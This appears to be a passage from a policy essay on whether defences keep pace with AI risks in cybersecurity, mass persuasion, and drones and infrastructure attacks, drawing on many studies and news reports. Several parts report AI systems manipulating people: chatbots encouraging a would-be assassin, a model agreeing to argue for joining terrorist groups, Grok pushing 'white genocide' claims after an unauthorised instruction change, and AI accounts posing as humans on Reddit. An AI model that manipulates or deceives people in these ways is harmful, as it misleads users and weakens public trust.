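The National Academies expect a dangerous period before AI improves security overall. Their report is an expert assessment without formal findings or recommendations. It compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Major incidents eventually led to better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The report warns that learning from disasters would do more harm this time, because society depends far more on computers and AI is advancing faster.

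The National Academies think restricting access to the strongest models or to the hardware that runs them could provide extra time, but probably not much. In the meantime, organisations would have to improve their basic security, and governments and markets would have to give them reasons to. Software makers have little incentive to act quickly when they don't bear much of the cost of a break-in.

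The long-term hope is that AI will continuously search, repair and monitor systems. This depends on a shared, current picture of the defender's network, which an outsider would find hard to copy. Defenders' advantage would therefore grow as they saw more of their own systems.

The evidence so far fits the near-term warning better than the long-term hope. Discovery has sped up enormously, but checking flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes still go only as fast as people can work. The companies that patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks show that repair can be fast when the same organisation finds the flaw, owns the code and employs the people who fix it. Most organisations buy their software and can't inspect or repair it, so they would benefit only if their suppliers worked this way and delivered updates that customers could install quickly and safely.

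## Can people and institutions resist AI persuasion at scale?

Persuasion is harder to measure than software security, where researchers can count flaws and check whether a patch works. The companies that build frontier models disagree about how much persuasive ability would be dangerous, and about whether to set a limit at all, so there is no agreed date for the start of the exposure window for persuasion.

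### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated persuasion from low to critical, and the company's recent models had reached "medium" by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion. It argued that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, and said it would keep banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Persuasion also doesn't fit well with OpenAI's test that a harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

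OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the subject again as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI sets no tiers for this risk and, unlike for the other three risks in the document, does not estimate its severity or probability. It prefers to watch for misuse after release.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't say how many changed minds, votes or deaths would count as severe. It does test models for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has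 a chapter on the subject that includes testing by outsiders.

Google recommends the lowest of its framework's three levels of protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself, but it doesn't say how strong those defences must be.

OpenAI's decision drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society needs to respond to AI persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He has a point, because a company that doesn't measure how persuasive its models are can't warn society when to respond. A company can also monitor a model after release only if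 the model runs on the company's own computers.

### From persuasion to catastrophe

Persuasion doesn't kill people by itself, so every proposed route to catastrophe needs a further step. For example, somebody might use it to subvert an election and bring to power a government that starts a war or can't be removed. The closest thing to a test case is Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed, or that AI contributed much. The remedy was also drastic, because it discarded the votes of more than nine million people.

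Inciting violence requires persuading far fewer people. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that had encouraged him. He was mentally ill and had thought about an attack before, so the chatbot's influence is unclear. Developers can make it harder to use chatbots for incitement, but an extremist needs only one capable model that agrees. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things such as joining a terrorist group. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never agreed, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without any trick to get around its safeguards. The test measured only whether models would try to persuade, not whether anyone would have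 believed them.

A third possibility is that people can no longer agree on evidence, so a society can't respond to an epidemic or an attack. One mechanism is the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a true report as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained some support when it was reported in text, but not when there was a video. Those experiments mostly predate convincing AI video, which may have made it easier to dismiss real videos too.

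The most direct way to use AI persuasion is to deceive a few powerful people. In 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers and two American politicians. The attempt apparently failed. A more convincing attempt during a military crisis could do enormous damage without changing public opinion. Governments can protect themselves with little effort by confirming important messages through a second channel, as long as officials still do so when they are in a hurry.

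### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants talked to a model that argued for one side of an issue, then rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

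Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned about 6,000 people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates.

| Topic | People the AI tried to persuade | Average shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues | Everyone, average across AI set-ups | 9.4 points |
| British political issues | Everyone, most persuasive set-up | 15.9 points |
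| British political issues | Initial opponents, most persuasive set-up | 26.1 points |
| US election, 2024 | Likely Trump voters, by an AI supporting Harris | 3.9 points |
| Canadian and Polish elections, 2025 | Supporters of the opposing candidate | About 10 points |

The effect was smallest in the United States, probably because most voters already had firm views on Trump. It was still about four times the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier US elections.

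Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, a technique many people had feared, made little difference to how persuasive it was. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Both worked mainly by getting the model to present more factual claims. With the extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. By 2025, anyone with modest technical skill could therefore have had a highly persuasive AI without any company's permission.

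Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and in all three countries they studied, the AIs supporting right-wing candidates made more of them than the other AIs did.

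*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters (including four world champions), and found the AI more persuasive. Earlier systems could not match professional debaters. The result covers only typed conversation, though, where a human can't use voice, appearance or personal standing.

Other comparisons with humans are less equal. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, while others talked with a chatbot. Any advantage for the chatbot could come from the conversation or the extra time rather than from better arguments.

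People who change their ratings on a survey don't necessarily act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well, including whether people signed real petitions, and found sizeable effects.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI persuades people as well as how much. Its nine studies, run at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one option and, in some conversations, to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

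On public policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did, and got more people to agree to sign a petition. The version instructed to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its responses, compared with 8.8 per cent for the version without those instructions, but was not significantly more persuasive. On health, the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. A company that only counts manipulative techniques could therefore misjudge how much influence a model has.

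Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most research on AI persuasion has used British and American participants, so its effect sizes may not apply to most of the world's voters.

### Paid participants and ordinary voters

All these experiments paid people for their attention. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to have at least five exchanges with the AI and didn't let them leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. Ordinary voters can close the conversation, check a claim or ask a friend, and they also hear from the other side.

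The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. That is a lot for a conversation of about nine minutes, but a campaign would lose more than half its gains within a month unless it held the conversations shortly before the vote.

A simple sum shows how much reach matters:

*shift in the whole electorate = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts*

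Suppose a campaign gets 1 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot, the chatbot moves them by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until the election. The average shift across all voters would be 0.04 points, which could decide only an extremely close election.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI conversations cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they found that ordinary methods were much easier to scale, since a campaign can buy more advertisements but can't easily get more strangers to talk to a chatbot.

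### Accounts that pose as people

AI-run accounts on social media avoid this problem by joining existing conversations. The best-known field evidence comes from an experiment that should not have taken place, in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts, which began posting in late 2024, posed as real people, including a trauma counsellor. Users said more than 100 times that a comment had changed their view. Reddit detected many of the accounts, but not all.

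The researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected. Their results probably overstate what AI accounts could do elsewhere, because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. But none of the users had agreed to take part or been paid, and most did not know they were talking to a machine.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. There is much less evidence that such operations change many minds. Most of the covert operations that OpenAI has exposed attracted few real readers, though the ones investigators find may be the clumsiest. AI made less difference to the 2024 elections than many people had predicted. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified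 around that year's major elections.

A group of accounts can also create a false impression that an opinion is popular, an effect that experiments on single conversations don't measure. Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that many AI personas could coordinate over months, each with its own history and style. Platforms have traditionally caught fake accounts by looking for repeated text and synchronised posts, and AI makes both easy to avoid.

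### Detecting fakes and labelling what is real

People are poor at spotting synthetic media. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies and found that viewers were right 55.5 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Detection software does better in the laboratory than in use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, and their scores were 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets.

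Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one item in 100 is synthetic, and a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine items. In 10,000 items it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A newsroom can investigate each alarm on an important video, but a platform with billions of posts would have too many to check.

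With provenance, a camera or AI program attaches a signed record of where a file came from, and anyone can later check the signature. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it, and OpenAI sits on the coalition's steering committee. The cryptography has worked for years, but deployment has lagged, and the record is useful only if every platform preserves and displays it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it put the notice in the video's description. A California law passed that year requires large platforms to show provenance information from January 2027.

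Provenance and detection do not address the kind of persuasion measured in the large experiments, where AIs persuaded people with typed arguments and participants often knew or suspected they were talking to a machine. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a policy message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Provenance and detection are better suited to countering forged evidence and impersonation, which matter most when the concern is that decision-makers will be deceived or that evidence will stop being trustworthy.

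### Corrections on platforms

Platforms can remove coordinated accounts or attach corrections to false posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users, as X already did. Such notes can reduce sharing if they appear early enough. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note on X reduced reposts by 46 per cent after it was attached. The reduction over the post's whole lifespan was only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

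That difference is a deployment lag of hours, and AI could shorten it by drafting notes faster. But X displays a note only after users with opposing views agree that it is helpful. That agreement takes time, and it is also why people trust the note.

### Warning people

One defense is to educate people before they meet a persuasive message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people. Before talking to a model that usually argued against their initial view, some participants read a short warning that AI can be persuasive. In the second study, another group was also told which side the model would take. The warnings reduced how much people's attitudes changed.

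A company could deploy such a warning to all its users within days. But an influence operation won't add one to its own chatbot or fake accounts, and people may soon ignore a warning they see every day, as they ignore cookie notices.

A warning may also do harm by making people resist an AI that has good evidence against their false beliefs. Hoes and colleagues found a related problem with fact-checks and media-literacy lessons in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). These interventions made people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. General distrust makes it harder to warn people about real dangers such as an epidemic.

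### Using AI to correct false beliefs

The most encouraging protection also relies on AI's ability to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory described their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered it point by point. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

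In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talk with GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it. GPT-4o was about as good at creating the belief as at reducing it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more favourably than the one that argued against them.

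Two further results favour defence. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Truth therefore gives the corrector some advantage, but only if whoever runs the model requires accuracy, which someone using an open-weight model to spread conspiracy theories would not do.

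Few people seek out a chatbot to challenge their beliefs, so the corrective dialogues the researchers tested have hardly been deployed, but a looser version is already widespread. Users of X regularly ask its chatbot, Grok, to judge claims in public arguments, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Whether this corrects more false beliefs than it creates depends on how accurate the chatbots are and whether people ask about their own false beliefs.

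Computer security defenders can permanently fix a flaw once they find it, but nobody can make people immune to false arguments while keeping them open to true ones. Each correction also takes some of the listener's attention. Producing another false claim with AI costs almost nothing, but people don't have more hours to read the replies. They depend on trusted sources for most of their fact-checking, and that trust takes years to build and can be lost much faster. Harm can also accumulate without any single event alerting people to it, so a society might notice only after its institutions had lost the authority to respond.

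### Do AI companions remove the limit on reach?

Sceptics think people's willingness to listen limits mass persuasion more than the quality of arguments does. Most voters pay little attention to politics, already have loyalties, and hear from both sides. If both campaigns use equally persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. AI's modest record in the 2024 elections supports this view, as do estimates by Chen, Kalla and colleagues of how hard it is to get people into the conversation.

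AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, weaken the argument because their users seek them out. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried one, and about half used one at least a few times a month. A companion can return to a subject for months, so its influence may not fade as it did in the experiments. If half of voters regularly used an assistant or companion that lastingly moved them by one point, the average shift across all voters would be half a point. That is more than ten times the effect of the campaign chatbot in the earlier example, although each person would barely notice the change.

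There is little evidence yet that companions have this effect. Most experiments last a single session, and research that follows the same people through repeated conversations, such as *Talk2AI* (2026), has only begun. Users might trust a companion about their feelings but not about politics, or stop using it if it started to lecture them. Experiments have also found that personalising arguments makes them little more persuasive, which suggests that a companion's knowledge of its user does not make it especially persuasive. But those experiments could not test a relationship that had lasted a year.

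The sceptics are probably right about persuaders who have to compete for attention, but their argument doesn't apply to whoever controls a popular assistant. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and reversed it. That one edit had reached everyone who used the system, and people noticed because it was so clumsy. To catch a subtler slant, people outside the companies would have to ask the major assistants the same political questions regularly and compare the answers over time. They can do this without the companies' cooperation, but not for private conversations with a companion that remembers its user.

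## Do defences keep pace with drones and other physical threats?

One company's chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, but a drone can strike only one place, and somebody has to build it and get it there. Physical threats include direct harm from machines such as drones, autonomous weapons and robots, as well as the harm that follows when somebody damages a system people depend on, such as the electricity grid.

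Drones killed at least 2,670 people, including combatants, in Sudan's civil war in 2025, seven times the figure for 2024, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That total would meet OpenAI's older definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths, but the deaths came from separate attacks over a year. Drones don't multiply as viruses do, so a catastrophe would probably require a state, or a group with similar resources, to launch very large numbers of them.

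Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, might do as much damage with far fewer people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that they could become weapons of mass destruction, because a small group could launch as many as it could afford without anyone steering each one. An attack on infrastructure could also kill thousands, but only if it stopped an essential service across a large region for weeks. General-purpose robots, which are meant to do many kinds of work in places built for people, have caused nothing close to this much harm, and there are still too few of them to cause it.

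### Who has armed drones?

Many armed groups now have access to drones. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, found such groups operating drones in at least 17 countries that year. Many of the groups adapted ordinary commercial models.

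Drone attacks in Colombia rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's count rose from 61 to 333, The Guardian reports. The two sources evidently count differently, but both show attacks increasing nearly fourfold or more in a year. Most of the attacks targeted police, soldiers and rival groups, so although they have been deadly, they have not come close to a catastrophe.

Cheap drones don't always favour the same side for long. In Myanmar they gave resistance groups an advantage against the army's fortified bases, but the army has since begun to catch up, as Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group explains in War on the Rocks. The resistance was attacking a government that had seized power in a coup, so calling one side the "attacker" and the other the "defender" doesn't imply which is in the right.

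### Ukraine and the jet-powered drones

Ukraine has the most experience of defending cities against drones. Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90 per cent failed to reach their targets, according to *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

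According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Russia expanded its production of attack drones in early 2026, while Ukraine expanded its production of the small interceptor drones that hunt them. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, and Russian launches then fell noticeably. But Russia was already preparing faster, jet-powered drones, and it launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jet-powered drones.

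Ukraine quickly improved its defences against Russia's jet-powered drones. It shot down about 55 per cent of the 2,730 launched in September, and on 6 December its commander-in-chief put the share at 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). But the number of drones getting through hardly changed, because Russia launched so many more.

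| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched per week | Share shot down | Not shot down per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 640 | 55% | About 290 |
| October | About 910 | About 67% | About 300 |
| One week in late November | About 1,110 | 77% | 255 |

The October row combines the 2,688 jet-powered drones shot down, from *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), with the report in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) that a third evaded interception. The November launch figure is calculated from the 255 drones not shot down, a count from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). All of these figures depend on Ukrainian military reports, and some of the drones that were not shot down may have missed their targets or failed.

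The arithmetic behind the table is simple:

*drones getting through = drones launched × (1 − share shot down)*

If Ukraine had still been shooting down only 55 per cent in late November, about 500 would have got through that week instead of 255. Ukraine's defence improved a great deal, but most of the improvement offset Russia's larger attacks. If launches doubled again, Ukraine would have to raise the share it shoots down from 80 to 90 per cent to keep the number getting through the same.

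Older, propeller-driven drones are a smaller problem. The commander-in-chief said Ukraine could stop 95 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the weather, although Vivdych put the figure at 91 per cent for the week in late November. Ballistic missiles are a much larger problem. Ukraine intercepted only 26 of them, or 8 per cent, between September and late November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

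This mixture helps explain how Ukraine's defences could improve while its people became less safe. Fenbert cites United Nations figures showing that 95 per cent more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025. Drones didn't cause all of those deaths, but a high interception rate against one weapon is a poor measure of how well a population is protected.

### Why cost per interception can mislead

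People often judge air defence by comparing the price of a drone with the price of whatever shoots it down. By this measure, the published figures look very bad for the defender.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One propeller-driven attack drone | $35,000 |
| Such drones per target actually hit | $350,000 |
| Missile for the NASAMS air defence system | Just over $1 million |
| Missile for the Patriot air defence system | Over $3 million |
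| One shot from a future laser, as promised | $3 |

The first four figures come from CSIS. Its estimate of the drone's cost is uncertain, since other estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000, and the second figure is calculated from the first. If one drone in ten hits its target, each hit takes ten drones. Russia's most cost-effective missile cost about $1 million per target hit, so the drone was cheaper per hit even though it usually failed.

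A Patriot missile costs more than 80 times as much as the drone, but Ukraine doesn't shoot down most drones with Patriots. It also uses much cheaper methods, including machine guns, electronic jamming and interceptor drones. CSIS couldn't calculate what Ukraine spent per drone stopped, because the data didn't show which method stopped each one. Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* explains that this figure is hard to determine even for interceptor drones, because armies buy them in batches and the price of one doesn't reflect how often they miss.

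The comparison also ignores what the defender would have lost. In Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, the US Army officer Peter Mitchell argues that an interceptor's price should be set against the damage it prevents. A defender could estimate the value of a shot like this:

*value of a shot = chance it works × chance the drone would otherwise hit × damage from a hit − cost of the shot*

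Suppose a $1 million missile stops a drone 80 per cent of the time, and a drone that isn't stopped has a 50 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. Firing the missile saves $3 million on average, after subtracting the missile's price, even though the drone cost only $35,000. If a hit would cause $2 million of damage, firing loses $200,000 on average, and the defender should use something cheaper or let the drone through.

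Mitchell mainly worries that the push for cheap drone defences will lead governments to neglect expensive ballistic missile defences, which have no cheap substitute. His best example is Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, when Iran launched 200 ballistic missiles in one night and, by his account, only a handful got past the defences. Ukraine has faced the same general kind of weapon, and the large difference in results seems to have come partly from how many suitable interceptors each country had. Ukraine's defence ministry says it needs more of them.

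Mitchell is right about the value of a shot, but missile production limits how many shots a defender can take. CSIS put American production at 137 NASAMS-type and 48 Patriot-type missiles a month. In late November 2026, Russia was launching jet-powered drones at a rate of about 4,800 a month. Even if Ukraine had received all 185 missiles made each month and none had missed, they would have stopped fewer than one drone in 25. American production may have grown since CSIS published its figures, but not by nearly enough to close that gap. Fenbert reports that F-16 fighters bring down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones and that the fighters' missiles are in short supply.

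Wouters (2026) therefore recommends a layered defence, with advanced systems for the most dangerous weapons and large numbers of cheap ones for the rest. The cheap systems also have to change quickly, because interceptors that work against one generation of drones may be too slow for the next.

### Protection away from the battlefield

Countries at peace face far fewer drones, but they have done much less to prepare. *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (ASIS International, 2026) reports that during the 2026 football World Cup, US agencies recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around US venues by 20 June. Careless hobbyists probably caused many of them, which is part of the difficulty, because police have to tell a nuisance from an attack within minutes.

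In the United States, the law caused much of the delay. Disabling a drone can break laws against destroying aircraft, and intercepting its signals can break laws against wiretapping. Congress exempted some federal agencies in 2018 but didn't give similar powers to state and local police until December 2025. The government also awarded $250 million in grants for protection against drones (White House, 2025).

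The new powers took effect on 1 July 2026, with many conditions. Officers can learn to detect drones through an online course, but must train in person at a single FBI centre before they may disable one, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. The United States has roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies, so about one in 400 had an officer trained there nearly eight years after the first federal exemption.

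That comparison is a little unfair, because most agencies will never need their own team and trained officers may help neighbouring agencies. There are also good reasons for the conditions. A badly used jammer could interfere with aircraft or emergency radios, and the rules forbid police from using their new powers solely to monitor or disrupt a lawful protest. But the equipment already existed, and the delay came from deciding who could use it and then training them.

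The European Union is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security*, published in February 2026, concentrates on civilian security, where the Commission says "important gaps and loopholes remain". According to *EU Commission Releases Action Plan For European Counter-UAS* (Magill, 2026), the plan calls for voluntary stress tests of critical infrastructure, non-binding guidelines for its operators and registration of all drones heavier than 100 grams. The plan also includes €250 million for watching land and sea borders, but it promises only a feasibility study for a common legal framework on stopping drones.

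Drone registration will help police identify careless owners and rule out legitimate flights, but it does little against someone who means harm and does not intend to register.

### Autonomy and robots, in demonstrations and in use

Defenders have used autonomous weapons for decades. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The task suits a machine because there is little time to decide and few harmless objects approach a warship at that speed, which makes targets much easier to identify than soldiers among civilians on a street.

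Evidence that weapons have attacked people on their own is weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to their operator. The panel didn't establish whether any of them had selected a human target. Reports of autonomous attacks are generally hard to verify, because the same type of drone can be guided by a pilot or by software, and the wreckage may not show which was used.

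Newer defensive systems are in use in Ukraine, but on a small scale. Ukraine's defence ministry says that private air defence groups have destroyed more than 60 targets with automated turrets, whereas all of the country's forces together destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October alone. Katola reports one brigade's claim that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered drone on 23 November. People can steer and aim ground robots remotely, so the shootdown doesn't show that this one acted on its own.

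Other systems are still largely unproven. Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that the United States sent thousands of AI-enabled Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East during its war with Iran, but that it is unclear whether they were deployed. The Pentagon also put more than $1 billion into research on lasers and similar weapons in the 2024 financial year. The newspaper counts this among the failed attempts to make shooting down drones cheaper, but Mitchell still considers lasers worth urgent investment.

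Much less is known about how people might misuse general-purpose robots. The malicious-use chapters in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not physical attack. The report also lists reasoning about physical space among the tasks that leading AI systems did surprisingly poorly in February. Models have advanced a great deal since then. But better spatial reasoning doesn't give a robot stronger hands or a longer-lasting battery, and filmed demonstrations usually take place in settings their makers have prepared.

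There are also few humanoid robots. Industry estimates suggest that companies shipped somewhat more than ten thousand in 2025. By late November 2026, Russia was launching about that many jet-powered drones every nine weeks.

### Losing power and getting it back

Attackers can damage infrastructure much faster than its owners can repair it. On 3 January 2026 an arson attack in Berlin cut power to about 45,000 households, or some 100,000 people, and to 74 care homes, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. The attackers may have planned it for months, but the damage itself was quick. Restoring power to everyone took around 100 hours, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026). The outage was the city's longest since the Second World War.

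The engineers used temporary connections to restore power before they had finished the permanent repairs. Germany's municipal utilities now want a national reserve of mobile generators and heating systems that could restore supply within 24 hours, Clean Energy Wire (2026) reports. If all 100,000 people affected by the attack had been without power for the full 100 hours, they would have lost 10 million person-hours of electricity. A reserve that worked within 24 hours would have reduced this to 2.4 million, without preventing the attack or speeding up the repair.

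Such an attack is far from catastrophic. If an outage causes one extra death a day for every 100,000 people, as assumed earlier for a cyberattack, one of this size and length would cause about four deaths. The rest of the city still had power, so hotels, relief organisations and soldiers could help. In a national outage there would be much less help nearby.

The worst delays involve large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then be used safely. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by advisers to the US government, cites average transformer waits that grew from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, when large ones took 80 to 210 weeks. The US Energy Department's *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) still lists long delivery times as a problem. The largest units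 weigh about 400 tons. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design on average, so one company's spare often won't fit another's network.

Some equipment brokers dispute that there is a shortage. They told POWER, a trade magazine, that utilities were too narrow in how they buy. If that is right, broader purchasing could shorten some waits without new factories.

Operators can keep supplying electricity during a two-year wait for a transformer by sending power along another route, installing a spare or rationing what is left. Ukraine has done all of this under repeated attack. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (April 2026) concluded that Russia had again failed to paralyse the country's power system, though it had weakened it significantly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has drawn lessons from Ukraine that it thinks also apply to cyberattacks, storms and accidental failures.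 One is that access to spare parts determined how quickly service recovered, according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine's wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says*.

Spare transformers protect a grid only until they run out. After nearly four years of war, a manager at one of Ukraine's largest energy companies told The Kyiv Independent that compatible equipment in Europe had become scarce and that reserves could run out within a year. In a hypothetical case, a country has 12 spare transformers, loses one a month and orders replacements on the first day. If delivery takes 120 weeks, the first replacement arrives after about 28 months, but the spares run out after 12. For the 16 months in between, every further loss reduces the electricity supply. The country could have closed that gap by ordering replacements 16 months before the first attack or by keeping a larger stock.

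### Factories, transport and presence

Production also limits attackers. Russia needed new assembly buildings and imported materials before it could launch drones in such numbers. CSIS cites a study that traced more than 80 per cent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Russia's attack drones to Western suppliers. Export controls on such parts can slow an attacker, but Russia has kept obtaining them through other countries. Ordinary electronics are much harder to control than the uranium needed for nuclear weapons.

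These limits matter far more for small groups than for states. A state at war can multiply its production within months, as Russia did with jet-powered drones. A group without factories has to buy or build each machine, store it and bring it near the target, which costs money and gives the police chances to notice. Someone who attacks infrastructure in person may be caught at the site, whereas a cybercriminal can run the same program against a thousand networks from home.

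Defenders also need physical equipment, such as radars, and protecting one stadium does nothing for the next. AI can improve the design of both drones and interceptors, and software that guides one machine can be copied to every other machine of the same type. But someone still has to manufacture and deliver the machines, so AI will probably change the balance between physical attack and defence more slowly than it has changed computer security.

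That could change if homes, hospitals and factories filled with general-purpose robots that get their software from a few manufacturers. An intruder who took control of one manufacturer's updates might reach every robot it had sold, and those robots would already be inside the buildings. Protection could still come first, because manufacturers have sold few of these robots so far and can build in secure updates and a physical off switch before they sell millions.

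## How long does a dangerous capability stay in few hands?

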